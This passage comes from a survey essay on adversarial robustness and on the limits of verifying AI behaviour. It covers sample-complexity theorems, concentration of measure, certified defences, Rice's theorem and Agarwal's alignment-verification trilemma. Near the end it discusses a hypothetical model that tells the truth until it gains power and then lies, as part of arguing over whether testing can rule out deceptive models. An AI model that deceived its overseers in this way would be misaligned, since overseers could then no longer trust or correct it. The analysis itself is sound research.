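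The theorems also assume that training finds the predictor in the class that is most robust to every allowed alteration of the training examples. Adversarial training only approximates this, because its inner attack can miss alterations that succeed. Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, consider this the main weakness of adversarial training, since an attacker may use a method that nobody tried during training. This objection is better than the one about coverage because it concerns failures inside the boxes that training is supposed to protect.

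The theory calls for a vote among robustly trained members, but developers normally train one network, which makes adversarial training a proper method. Montasser and colleagues left open whether proper learning fails for the network designs that people use. There are signs that it might, as Montasser notes that adversarially trained networks often do far better under attack on their training images than on new ones. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest that voting might reduce this gap, but have not tested the idea on networks. Adding more networks is not enough by itself. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve in the ordinary way, and attacks on the whole group still succeeded on 91.1% of digits. A vote helps only where its members fail on different inputs, and ordinary networks tend to fail on the same ones. This result does not contradict the theory, because the twelve networks were not robustly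 trained.

Robust votes can also take a lot of computation. Montasser proved that for some classes of VC dimension d, any learner that works by repeated robust training needs at least 2ᵈ⁺¹ − 1 runs, regardless of how much data it has. For d = 10, that is 2,047 runs. Many natural classes, such as linear classifiers, need far fewer. The requirements are also lower if the learner only has to match the best predictor under a slightly stronger attacker. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2025) gives a simpler learner for that case, whose output stays close to a member of the class.

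Lange and colleagues designed an algorithm for Gaussian-distributed inputs that provably finds a predictor both accurate and robust, without relying on an ideal training procedure. At best, its running time is the number of dimensions raised to a power of roughly 1/ε², where ε is the allowed loss of accuracy. With 784 dimensions and ε = 0.1, that is 784¹⁰⁰, or about 10²⁸⁹, steps, ignoring all other factors. For large modern systems, they write, robustness of this kind "remains far from reach". High dimension is therefore a real obstacle here because of the computing time it requires.

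### Which kind of protection the argument rules out

The coverage argument shows that finite training cannot guarantee total correctness if its fourth premise is weakened to say that finite training data do not determine the right answer on every possible input. Even the threshold learner, which had the simplest possible task and 500 examples, was wrong on some inputs. A learner may still happen to be right on every input, so the argument does not show that total correctness is impossible.

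The argument does not rule out robustness around ordinary inputs. The theorem of Montasser and colleagues is a counterexample to the claim that finite training can never protect infinitely many altered inputs. In practice, adversarially trained networks still misclassify about half of attacked CIFAR-10 photographs, but the number of possible images does not explain why.

This reply is limited for language models because it requires a known set of perturbations that leave the correct answer unchanged. Montasser and colleagues consider an extreme case, where the attacker may replace any input with any other. The best predictor then always gives the same answer, so robust learning is easy but useless. Someone who writes a jailbreak from scratch has almost that much freedom, because they don't have to stay close to an ordinary prompt. A developer who wants a guarantee against such a person needs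 a model that is correct on nearly every input, and the coverage argument does apply to that goal. Otherwise, the developer has to settle for security within a budget.

The argument concerns whether failures exist, not how hard they are to find, so a network could still be secure against attackers with limited resources. Its proponents recommend defences that depend on this difference. In their paper on malware, Wang and colleagues randomly delete some of each input's features, during training and in use, so that an attacker cannot easily tell which features matter. They write that they aim to make the adversarial space harder to search efficiently, not to cover all of it. Counting the possible inputs cannot show whether they succeeded, because that depends on how well attackers can search.

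## How dimension and data limit learned robustness

A training set large enough for ordinary accuracy can still be too small for robustness, although the number of possible inputs does not by itself prevent robust learning. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this shortfall for a simple artificial problem, in which it grows with dimension. They also found signs of it on photographs. A network they trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 resisted attacks on nearly all of its training images but only 47% of new ones.

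### Why robustness can need more examples

The artificial problem has two classes, +1 and −1, and each input consists of d numbers. Inputs of class +1 scatter around an unknown centre θ, and inputs of class −1 around −θ. The entries of θ are typically about 1 in size. The random noise added to each number has size σ, which can be as large as a constant times d^(1/4), so in high dimensions any single number is weak evidence of the class.

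One labelled example is enough for 99% ordinary accuracy. The learner multiplies the example by its label and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. Suppose the dimension d is 10,000 and the noise level σ is 5. On a new input, the signal moves the score about 10,000 toward the correct label, while the noise mostly cancels and typically shifts the score by about 2,600, so the classifier is almost never wrong.

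An attacker who can change each number by up to ε = 0.25 can lower the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, as with any linear classifier. Weights learned from one training example contain all of its noise, so they average about 4 in size and the attacker can subtract about 10,200 from the score. This cancels the signal, and the classifier is wrong about half the time. Averaging four examples halves the noise in the weights, so the attacker can subtract only about 5,400 and the classifier is still nearly always right.

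In general, Schmidt and colleagues showed that a number of examples proportional to ε²√d is enough to bring the robust risk down to 1%, for ε up to 1/4. They also proved that no learning algorithm can do much better. If θ is random and σ is at the top of its range, then

n ≤ c · ε²√d / log d implies an expected robust risk of at least ½(1 − 1/d)

where n is the number of examples and c is a constant. A robust risk of one half is no better than always giving the same answer.

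More computing power does not help, because the examples do not contain enough information. The proof runs as follows:

1. Give the learner unlimited computing power, so that it can extract everything the n examples reveal about θ. Call its best estimate z.
2. Given what the learner knows, new inputs of class +1 scatter around z, and new inputs of class −1 scatter in the same way around −z.
3. When examples are few and noisy, the best estimate stays close to zero, and every entry of z is smaller than ε.
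4. The attacker can therefore subtract z from every +1 input and add z to every −1 input. Both classes now scatter around zero, and no classifier can tell them apart.

The attacker's change depends only on the training examples, so the same change defeats every algorithm.

This effect of dimension is real but much milder than the coverage argument implies. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55, whereas covering the input space would take about 10³⁶⁹⁹ boxes. With ε = 0.25, ε²√d is only about 3.5, so the theorem cannot explain on its own why CIFAR-10 is so hard. The theorem matters because the gap appears even in a very easy problem. Schmidt and colleagues point out that any harder problem that can simulate this one has the same gap.

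The gap can also disappear when the data take only two values. Suppose every input value is −1 or +1 and matches the pattern of its class slightly more often than not. A classifier that first rounds each value to −1 or +1 removes any change smaller than 1, so one example is again enough. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and Schmidt and colleagues found that adding a fixed thresholding layer, without otherwise changing the network or its training, made a digit classifier almost as robust at ε = 0.1 as the best then known. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, which contains more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did.

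### Blind spots in robust networks

If missing data is the problem, attacks should succeed more often on images that are unlike the training set. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested this in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, mostly on networks that Mądry and colleagues had trained. Distance between raw pixels is a poor measure of similarity, so they compared images by their activations in a late layer of a network. They defined an image's distance from the training set as its average distance, measured this way, to the five nearest training images. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (a set of small pictures of clothing), attacks tended to succeed more often as this distance grew.

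Their comparison between datasets is less convincing. Attacks succeeded on 6.4% of correctly classified test images from Fashion-MNIST, 9.7% from MNIST and 37.9% from CIFAR-10, and an estimate of how much the test images differ from the training images rises in the same order. But there are only three datasets, each with a different ε, and Fashion-MNIST's test images are farther from their training images than MNIST's are when measured by the simpler average distance.

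They then created images in blind spots by slightly changing the contrast and brightness of test images:

x′ = αx + β

where pixel values run from −0.5 to 0.5. The attack started from x′, and its limit shrank in proportion to α, so that a lower contrast did not make it easier. The table shows the results for MNIST. Its fourth column, which follows from the settings, gives the highest value to which the attacker can raise a black pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

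| α | β | Attack limit | Highest value of a black pixel | Ordinary accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 98.2% | 9.70% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 98.3% | 15.20% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 98.4% | 52.30% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 98.4% | 82.45% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 98.5% | 82.50% |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 98.5% | 95.45% |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 98.1% | 99.95% |

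The network classified the faded digits as well as the originals but lost nearly all its robustness. Zhang, Chen and colleagues conclude that the faded digits lie in regions where valid images exist but training images are scarce. Their distance measure fits this explanation poorly. For α = 0.7 and β = 0, the distances from the training set barely changed, while attack success rose from 9.7% to 82.45%.

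The fourth column suggests a more specific cause. Attack success rises steadily with the highest value a black pixel can reach. The network trained on digits with a pure black background and on changes of at most 0.3, so it could do well by ignoring anything darker than about 0.3. That rule fails once the background turns grey. Schmidt and colleagues mention evidence that adversarially trained MNIST networks do learn such thresholds.

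The grey background and the attack together move the digit outside the box around the original, so the experiment does not contradict the network's robustness on ordinary MNIST digits. It shows that a network can stay accurate on slightly different images but lose its robustness. Zhang, Chen and colleagues go further and argue that no practical amount of training data could cover all the blind spots of a dataset like CIFAR-10. The faded digits are weak evidence for this claim, because they have the same 784 dimensions as the originals. Training on digits of varied contrast might well make the network robust on them, and the researchers acknowledge that altered training images could remove some blind spots.

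### Are some adversarial examples unavoidable?

More data would not help if no robust classifier existed. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, argue that for some problems none does. Their proof relies on concentration of measure, which here means that in high dimensions almost all of a sphere lies close to any region that covers half of it. For inputs on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, the argument has four steps:

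1. Any classifier divides the sphere among its labels. Choose a label that covers at most half of it, so that the other labels cover at least half.
2. Expand the region of the other labels by a distance ε in every direction. By a classical result called the isoperimetric inequality, the expanded region is at least as large as a half-sphere expanded by ε.
3. An expanded half-sphere leaves out at most √(π/8) · exp(−(n−1)ε²/2) of the sphere. For n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, that is about one part in 7.4 million.
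4. Only inputs in this tiny remainder can have the chosen label and be more than ε away from every other label.

If the inputs of the chosen class are spread evenly over the sphere, nearly all of them are vulnerable or already misclassified. This holds for every classifier, regardless of its training data.

The result depends heavily on the assumption about how the inputs are spread. If a class is nowhere more than V times as dense as an even spread, the share of safe inputs can be up to V times as large. In the example, the theorem guarantees nothing once V exceeds 7.4 million.

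Real images lie in a cube rather than on a sphere, because each pixel value has a fixed range. For ordinary Euclidean distance in a cube with sides of length 1, Shafahi and colleagues proved that a random member of the class is vulnerable or misclassified with probability at least

1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

where U is the highest density of the class compared with an even spread. A change of 8/255 in all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean length of about 1.74. At that ε, the theorem gives no guarantee once U is above roughly 2 billion. This may sound like an extreme density, but in 3,072 dimensions it is easy to reach. A class that keeps just 31 of its values in one half of their range is already 2³¹ times as dense as an even spread, which is more than 2 billion. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar colours, and that restricts the images far more. Shafahi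 and colleagues also acknowledge that their bound for the cube is weak when the attacker has a limit on the change to each pixel, which is the case that adversarial training most often addresses.

"Are adversarial examples inevitable?" tests the role of dimension by enlarging MNIST. Replacing each pixel with a 2×2 block of identical pixels produces 56×56 digits and doubles all Euclidean distances. The paper proves that the best achievable robustness is otherwise unchanged, and adversarial training on the enlarged digits gave results that match the proof. The enlarged digits have 3,136 dimensions, close to the 3,072 of CIFAR-10, and both datasets have ten classes, yet the CIFAR-10 classifier was far easier to fool. The paper attributes the difference to the greater variety of the photographs, which makes the classes less dense.

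Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that if a robust classifier exists, at least one class must have nearly all of its inputs in a set whose volume shrinks exponentially with dimension. This is because a robustly classified input must lie at least ε from the boundary of the region with its label, and shrinking a high-dimensional region by ε removes almost all of its volume. For example, reducing the radius of a ball in 3,072 dimensions from 1 to 0.99 leaves about 4 parts in 10¹⁴ of its volume.

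Concentration alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, since two classes might be concentrated in the same place. Pal and colleagues therefore also require the sets where the classes are concentrated to stay almost entirely separate when expanded by 2ε. A robust classifier then exists, because it can give each set's label to every point within ε of that set.

They illustrate this with two classes on a sphere. The inputs of the first all lie within 0.1 of one point, and their density grows without limit towards that point. The second class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. A classifier that draws its boundary at distance 0.1 leaves only about a tenth of the first class vulnerable when ε = 0.01, and in high dimensions almost none of the second. The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues gives no guarantee here because V is infinite. The two results are compatible because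 the theorem concerns spread-out inputs, not concentrated ones like those in the first class.

Pal and colleagues consider human vision a very good, though imperfect, robust classifier. If they are right, their theorem implies that natural images are concentrated. Schmidt and colleagues use human vision in a similar way against a related impossibility result, because a bound that applies to every classifier must apply to people too. The argument is persuasive for the small changes that fool undefended networks, but it cannot measure how robust human vision is. Nobody can compute gradients through a person's visual system, so researchers can only test people on images built to fool a network.

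A robust classifier may exist but be impossible to learn from the available data, and Pal and colleagues say they give no general method for finding one. So for photographs, the shortage of examples that Schmidt and colleagues describe is a more plausible obstacle than geometry.

### Robustness that fades during training

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that long training makes adversarially trained networks less accurate on attacked test images, whereas ordinary networks usually benefit from long training even after they fit every training image. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, accuracy on attacked test images peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the first scheduled reduction in the size of the weight updates. It then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, although the loss on attacked training images kept falling. On ImageNet at 4/255, accuracy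 under attack fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. They named this effect robust overfitting. The decline is gradual and also occurs under multi-step attacks, unlike the sudden collapse that single-step training can cause. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows the same peak and decline in a ResNet-18.

Stopping at the peak is a simple remedy, and it accounts for much of what looked like progress. The standard method with early stopping reached 56.8%, against a published 56.6% for TRADES, a more elaborate method that researchers had regarded as a substantial improvement. Rice and colleagues chose the peak by looking at test images, which slightly inflates the result. They also tried several forms of regularisation and image augmentation. Used alone, only a method that drew on additional unlabelled images did better than early stopping, and its results varied a lot from one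 pass to the next.

Robust overfitting is good evidence that the data are a limiting factor. Adversarial training protects the boxes around its 50,000 training photographs much better than the boxes around new ones, which supports the worry about coverage. Because training can find weights that resist attacks around the training photographs, neither the network's size nor the search for attacks fully explains the failures on new photographs.

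### Synthetic images and larger networks

Researchers have since enlarged the training set with artificial images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues measured what this achieves in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images from generators of varying quality. One of the formulas that they fitted to the resulting losses is

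L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images and the other letters are constants. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. Both B and E depend on how realistic the synthetic images are, so poor images limit robustness even in unlimited supply.

According to the formulas, the previous best network was too large for the amount of data it had trained on. A network less than a third of its size, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, classified 71.59% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, at ε = 8/255. The previous best had scored 70.69%. The study's best network trained on 500 million samples, mostly synthetic, and scored 73.71%, with 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images. Another network, trained on synthetic images alone, reached 71.7%. That is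 much higher than the 56.8% that Rice and colleagues obtained with the original photographs, although the networks and attacks differ too.

The fitted formulas also predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic images and unlimited computation. This prediction is uncertain because the best network took only a little over 10²¹ operations to train, about a billionth of the computation at which the curve gets close to that level.

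To find out where a limit might come from, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 attacked images that their best network misclassified. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled them. By the team's criteria, 727 no longer showed their original class, and for 39% of those, the network and most of the people chose the same new class. If people classified all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. Excluding the 727 images raises the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

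For about 7% of test images, the allowed changes could produce a picture that no longer deserved its label. This is a rough estimate, because the study used three labellers from the research team. A classifier that agreed with people on those pictures would lose points on the benchmark, so 100% accuracy is the wrong target for this perturbation set.

### The best scores in 2025 and 2026

The main public record of robust accuracy is RobustBench, a leaderboard that ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Bunzel listed its best results in July 2026:

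| Dataset | Allowed change per value | Best accuracy under AutoAttack | Ordinary accuracy of the same network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% |

All three networks use MeanSparse, a 2024 technique that modifies a network after adversarial training, and the leaderboard contained no model from 2025 or 2026. The leading CIFAR-10 score had risen by less than two points since Bartoldson and colleagues reported 73.71%. Even against the leading network, an attacker can still succeed on about one in four unselected CIFAR-10 photographs. The leaderboard is incomplete, however, and networks trained on much larger collections of web images have scored higher on ImageNet.

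Work from 2026 mostly builds on these older networks. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) replaces the final layer of existing robust networks with one that compares distances to typical members of each class, and reports that this makes them more robust. The new layer has abrupt jumps that make gradient-based attacks unreliable, so Wang also had to design a stronger test that attacks smoother substitutes for the network.

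*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, November 2026) reports AutoAttack scores for four ImageNet networks at 4/255. A ResNet-101 with 44.5 million weights scored 42.2%, a vision transformer with 86.6 million scored 49.7%, and two networks with nearly 200 million scored 60.1% and 62.3%. The larger networks scored higher, though their training recipes also differed. The top score is slightly above the leaderboard's, but it comes from a sample of 1,000 images, so its margin of error is about three points.

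Reznik and colleagues also tested these networks on images other than the benchmark photographs. They used an image generator to find pictures that one robust network confidently put in one class and another robust network in a different class, then asked 60 people to choose between the two classes. Each of the four networks agreed with individual people about half the time. This is partly due to the design, because two networks that always disagree must average 50% agreement with people, but none of the four did clearly better than the others. The results for 17 other robust networks, which were not used to create the pictures, are more informative. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

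## Proofs over bounded regions and arguments from unbounded inputs

A short computation can prove that a network gives the same label to infinitely many inputs, as long as they all lie in a bounded region. Researchers call such a proof a certificate. It settles whether a stronger attack would find an error that the attack used in adversarial training missed. Certificates work well for small neighbourhoods of images. Inputs to language models and agents have no natural boundary, and several recent papers argue that nobody can certify the behaviour of these systems in general.

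### Interval bound propagation

The simplest way to produce a certificate is to replace every number in the network with an interval that must contain it. Take a network with two inputs, two neurons and a score:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

s = h₁ − h₂

The network answers "A" if s is positive and "B" otherwise. For the input (0.6, 0.4), h₁ is 1, h₂ is 0.2 and s is 0.8, so the answer is A. Suppose an attacker may change each input by up to 0.1. Then:

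1. x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and x₂ lies between 0.3 and 0.5.
2. x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and so does h₁.
3. x₁ − x₂ lies between 0 and 0.4, and so does h₂.
4. The score is therefore at least 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4.

The answer is A everywhere in the box, and the proof took only a few additions. If the attacker may change each input by up to 0.2, the same method gives a lower bound of zero, which proves nothing, even though the network is safe for any change below 0.4. The method fails to prove this because it combines the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂. These cannot occur together, since h₁ is smallest when x₁ is low and h₂ is largest when x₁ is high. Interval bounds leave many true claims unproved, though any claim they do prove is true.

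The intervals grow wider with every layer, so they are useless for most deep networks unless developers train the networks using them. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma explain in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that such training minimises the loss at the worst corner of the final box, which is an upper bound on the true worst-case loss. Networks trained on tighter bounds usually do worse, apparently because those bounds make the loss jump abruptly, which makes it harder to minimise. The best recent methods mix the interval loss with the loss from an ordinary attack. Melis and colleagues also use an adversarially trained network as a teacher. They train a second network, the student, on attacked images, using the teacher's probabilities on clean images as targets.

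After training, a more exact program called a verifier checks each test image. It can split the box into smaller pieces and bound each one separately, which gives an exact answer if it runs for long enough. In the worst case, the running time grows exponentially with the size of the network.

The teacher resisted attacks better than the student, but its robustness was much harder to prove. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the teacher resisted AutoAttack on 41.99% of test images and the student on 36.69%. The verifier proved that the student was correct throughout the box for 35.84% of the images, so the student's true robust accuracy is between 35.84% and 36.69%. For the teacher, the verifier could not finish any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Melis and colleagues record this as a certified accuracy of about 0%, which is a rough figure from so few images and reflects the verifier's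 limits as much as the teacher's.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives certificates for networks of any size because the proof ignores what happens inside them. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common label. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the most common label stays the same under any change whose Euclidean length is below

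R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, a normally distributed number has a 99% chance of being less than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

The formula works because a small change to the input shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds overlap. A change of length r shifts the cloud by r/σ standard deviations. In the worst case, where the decision boundary is flat and at right angles to the shift, Φ⁻¹(p_A) falls by r/σ and Φ⁻¹(p_B) rises by r/σ. The runner-up label cannot become more likely than the top label until these two values are equal, which happens at r = R. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, R is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16. At that distance, both labels could have a probability of one half.

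Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so developers estimate it. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses 100 noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image to choose the label and another 10,000 to find a lower limit on p_A, accepting a 0.1% chance that the limit is too high. It sets p_B to 1 − p_A, which reduces the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), and the classifier abstains if the limit is below one half. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, the lower limit on p_A is only about 0.9993, so with σ = 0.25 these settings cap the certified radius at 0.80.

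*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) gives a guarantee without sampling, so it needs no margin for sampling error. Its network never increases the distance between two inputs, so moving the input by a length r moves the output by at most r. If a two-class network of this kind gives a score of 0.5, no input change shorter than 0.5 can bring the score to zero and flip the answer. Most of the network's layers rotate or reflect their inputs, which preserves distances exactly. The largest version has about 2 billion weights.

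### What recent certificates cover

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network provably classifies correctly across the whole allowed region. The table gives results from Melis and colleagues and from Hu and colleagues. SortNet is an older specialised network that Melis and colleagues include for comparison.

| Images | Allowed change | Method | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
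|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 per value | Interval bounds with a teacher | 98.85% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 per value | Interval bounds with a teacher | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | Interval bounds with a teacher | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean length 36/255 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet | Euclidean length 36/255 | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% |
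| ImageNet | Euclidean length 1 | LipNeXt | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Methods that use random noise can certify robustness at larger radii. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports certified accuracies of 44.3% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.75 and 32.7% on ImageNet at a radius of 1.5.

The 81.7% for CIFAR-10 applies only to a tiny region. A change of length 36/255, spread evenly over 3,072 colour values, alters each by about two thirds of the smallest step in an 8-bit file. At 8/255 per value, the usual size in work on adversarial training, the best certified accuracy in the table is 40.39%, whereas the leading network on RobustBench scores 75.28% under attack. Those networks differ in size and training data, so the need for a proof doesn't explain the whole gap, but anyone who wants a proof for changes of 8/255 currently has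 to accept a much less accurate network.

Each certificate covers only the changes in its own threat model. *CertMask* (2025) certifies classifiers against patches, where the attacker can completely repaint a small square of the image. A patch that covers 1% of a 224×224 colour image contains about 1,500 colour values. If each changes by half its range, the total change has a length of about 19, far outside a certified radius of 1. A certificate against patches also gives no protection against faint changes spread over the whole image.

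A certificate also shows only that the label is constant within a region, not that the label is right. The region surrounds the picture the network receives, which an attacker may already have altered. If the alteration was smaller than the certified radius, the original would have received the same label. After a larger alteration, the picture can have a valid certificate for the wrong label. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that users may expect more from "guaranteed" robustness than it delivers, and that practitioners lack clear criteria for judging certification schemes.

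### Memory and unbounded computation

An image classifier treats each picture separately, but an agent with memory can base its next action on everything that has happened so far. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models*, defines an interaction history as a sequence of observations and actions:

h = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₜ, aₜ)

If there are 100 possible observations and 10 possible actions at each step, there are 1,000ᵗ histories of length t, or 10⁶⁰ after 20 steps. A tester could try all 100 observations on an agent without memory, but an agent with memory may react to the same observation differently after each history. Limiting the memory makes the number of cases finite, but even one kilobyte can be in about 10²⁴⁰⁸ different states.

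As with images, the number of possible inputs doesn't by itself rule out a guarantee. Suppose an agent can make payments only through a short program that rejects any transfer above $100. If a programmer checks that no single step can let a larger transfer through, it follows by induction that none can get through, however long the history. The proof doesn't depend on how complex the agent is.

Undecidability is a stronger obstacle than a large count. Rice's theorem, from 1953, concerns properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) includes the standard proof, which runs as follows for one example:

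1. Suppose a checker could tell, for any program, whether it would ever print a certain forbidden sentence.
2. Take any program M and any input w. Write a new program that runs M on w, discards the result and then prints the forbidden sentence.
3. The new program prints the sentence if M eventually stops, and never prints it if M runs forever.
4. The checker could therefore tell whether any program stops on any input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

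*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) extends the theorem to interactive agents by treating the whole exchange between agent and environment as one computation whose output is the history. Similar arguments appear in an earlier survey, *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), which lists several consequences of Rice's theorem, including that no general method can check whether a robot's behaviour is ethical and legal.

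The theorem applies only to a class of systems that can run every possible program. An image classifier performs a fixed number of steps and always stops, so the theorem does not cover it. Researchers have shown that transformers, the networks behind language models, can imitate any program under idealisations such as unlimited numerical precision or unlimited room to write out intermediate steps. A real model has finite precision, a finite context window and a limit on the length of its answer. Its behaviour is therefore decidable in principle, because someone with unlimited time could try every input. In *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, Spelda and Stritecky (2025) make a related complaint about a result on censoring model outputs, which they consider important but difficult to apply to real models. The idealisation is more realistic for an agent that can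 store files and keep running indefinitely.

### Agarwal's trilemma

Most developers care less about what is decidable in principle than about what they can check in a reasonable time. Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, asks whether any procedure could certify that an AI system is aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues its intended objectives. She lists three properties that a full certificate would need:

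- Soundness: the procedure never certifies a misaligned system.
- Generality: it certifies every aligned system, and the certificate covers all inputs without any bound.
- Tractability: its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the system.

Agarwal argues that a method for checking a model can have any two of three properties, soundness, generality and speed, but not all three. A program that examines every linear piece of a network is sound and general, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with depth. A proof over a bounded box can be sound and quick, but it doesn't cover the rest of the input space. A learned score of how much people like a model's answers is quick and applies to any model, but a misaligned model can still score well.

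The theorem relies on three separate barriers, of which the computational one is the best supported. Deciding whether a network with a common type of unit satisfies a simple linear condition is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time method exists if P ≠ NP, as is widely believed. For idealised transformers, the problem is undecidable by Rice's theorem.

Another barrier rests on the claim that two networks can compute the same function yet differ in alignment because their internal workings differ. This conflicts with another of Agarwal's assumptions, that alignment depends only on what a system computes. Her main example does not support the claim either. In it, agents trained on a video game with a coin always at the end of the level learned to run to the end instead of learning to get the coin. Such an agent behaves differently from a coin-seeking one when the coin is elsewhere, so the two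 compute different functions.

The remaining barrier is finite evidence. Agarwal infers that a quick procedure, because its running time is limited, can examine only finitely many inputs, and that two systems could agree on all of those and differ elsewhere. Interval bound propagation is a counterexample, because it uses the network's weights to cover an infinite set of inputs in one pass. The trilemma still holds despite these objections, because the computational barrier alone rules out having all three properties.

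Agarwal holds that relaxing any one property makes certification possible again. Restricting the certificate to a bounded domain relaxes one property, but it doesn't quite suffice because the NP-completeness result already holds on bounded domains. The developer must also keep the network small or accept a procedure that, like interval bounds, fails to certify some good networks.

Developers can instead settle for probabilistic assurance. If a model passes 3,000 independent random tests without a failure, its failure rate on inputs of the same kind is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. But an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random, so this bound doesn't cover deliberate attacks. Randomised smoothing avoids the problem because the defender supplies the randomness. Its guarantee is also probabilistic, but it holds for any input the attacker picks in the ball.

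Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, goes much further and calls it logically impossible to achieve perfect safety through machine learning. Developers use machine learning because they cannot write down all the rules for good behaviour. Yao argues that training examples could teach a rule fully only if somebody had already worked out how it applies in every context. This argument applies the coverage argument to rules instead of images and has the same weakness, because networks generalise from examples that people can label without stating a rule. Yao also argues that verifying safety is computationally intractable in the worst case, but particular systems could still be easy to verify.

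### Functions that agree on every test

The philosopher Marcus Arvan argues only from the fact that evidence is finite, without assuming anything about computing time. In Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, he compares two functions that a language model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell them the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. All the evidence from before that date fits both. The date has passed, but the argument works with any later one. Since infinitely many such functions fit any set of test results, Arvan concludes that testing and interpretability research can never show a model to be aligned. He thinks only the methods societies use on people, such as policing, deterrence and social pressure, can produce adequately aligned behaviour.

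The argument closely resembles the riddle of induction that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in the 1950s. Goodman called an object "grue" if someone examines it before a certain date and finds it green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits two incompatible predictions about the next one. Goodman concluded that evidence supports a prediction only when combined with some reason to prefer one description to another, not that nobody can predict the colour of emeralds.

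Arvan's argument gives no such reasons because it relies on the number of functions, not on how likely training is to produce each one. Suppose training produces a truthful model with a probability of 99%. The remaining 1% is divided among models that start lying in different future years: half for the first year, a quarter for the second, and so on. There are infinitely many of these dishonest models, but their combined probability is only 1%. If the proportions were reversed, the same tests would give the same results, but the danger would be severe. The danger depends on these probabilities, which the number of functions does not determine. Similarly, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, consider it uninformative that some settings of a network's weights have a property, because training may never find those settings.

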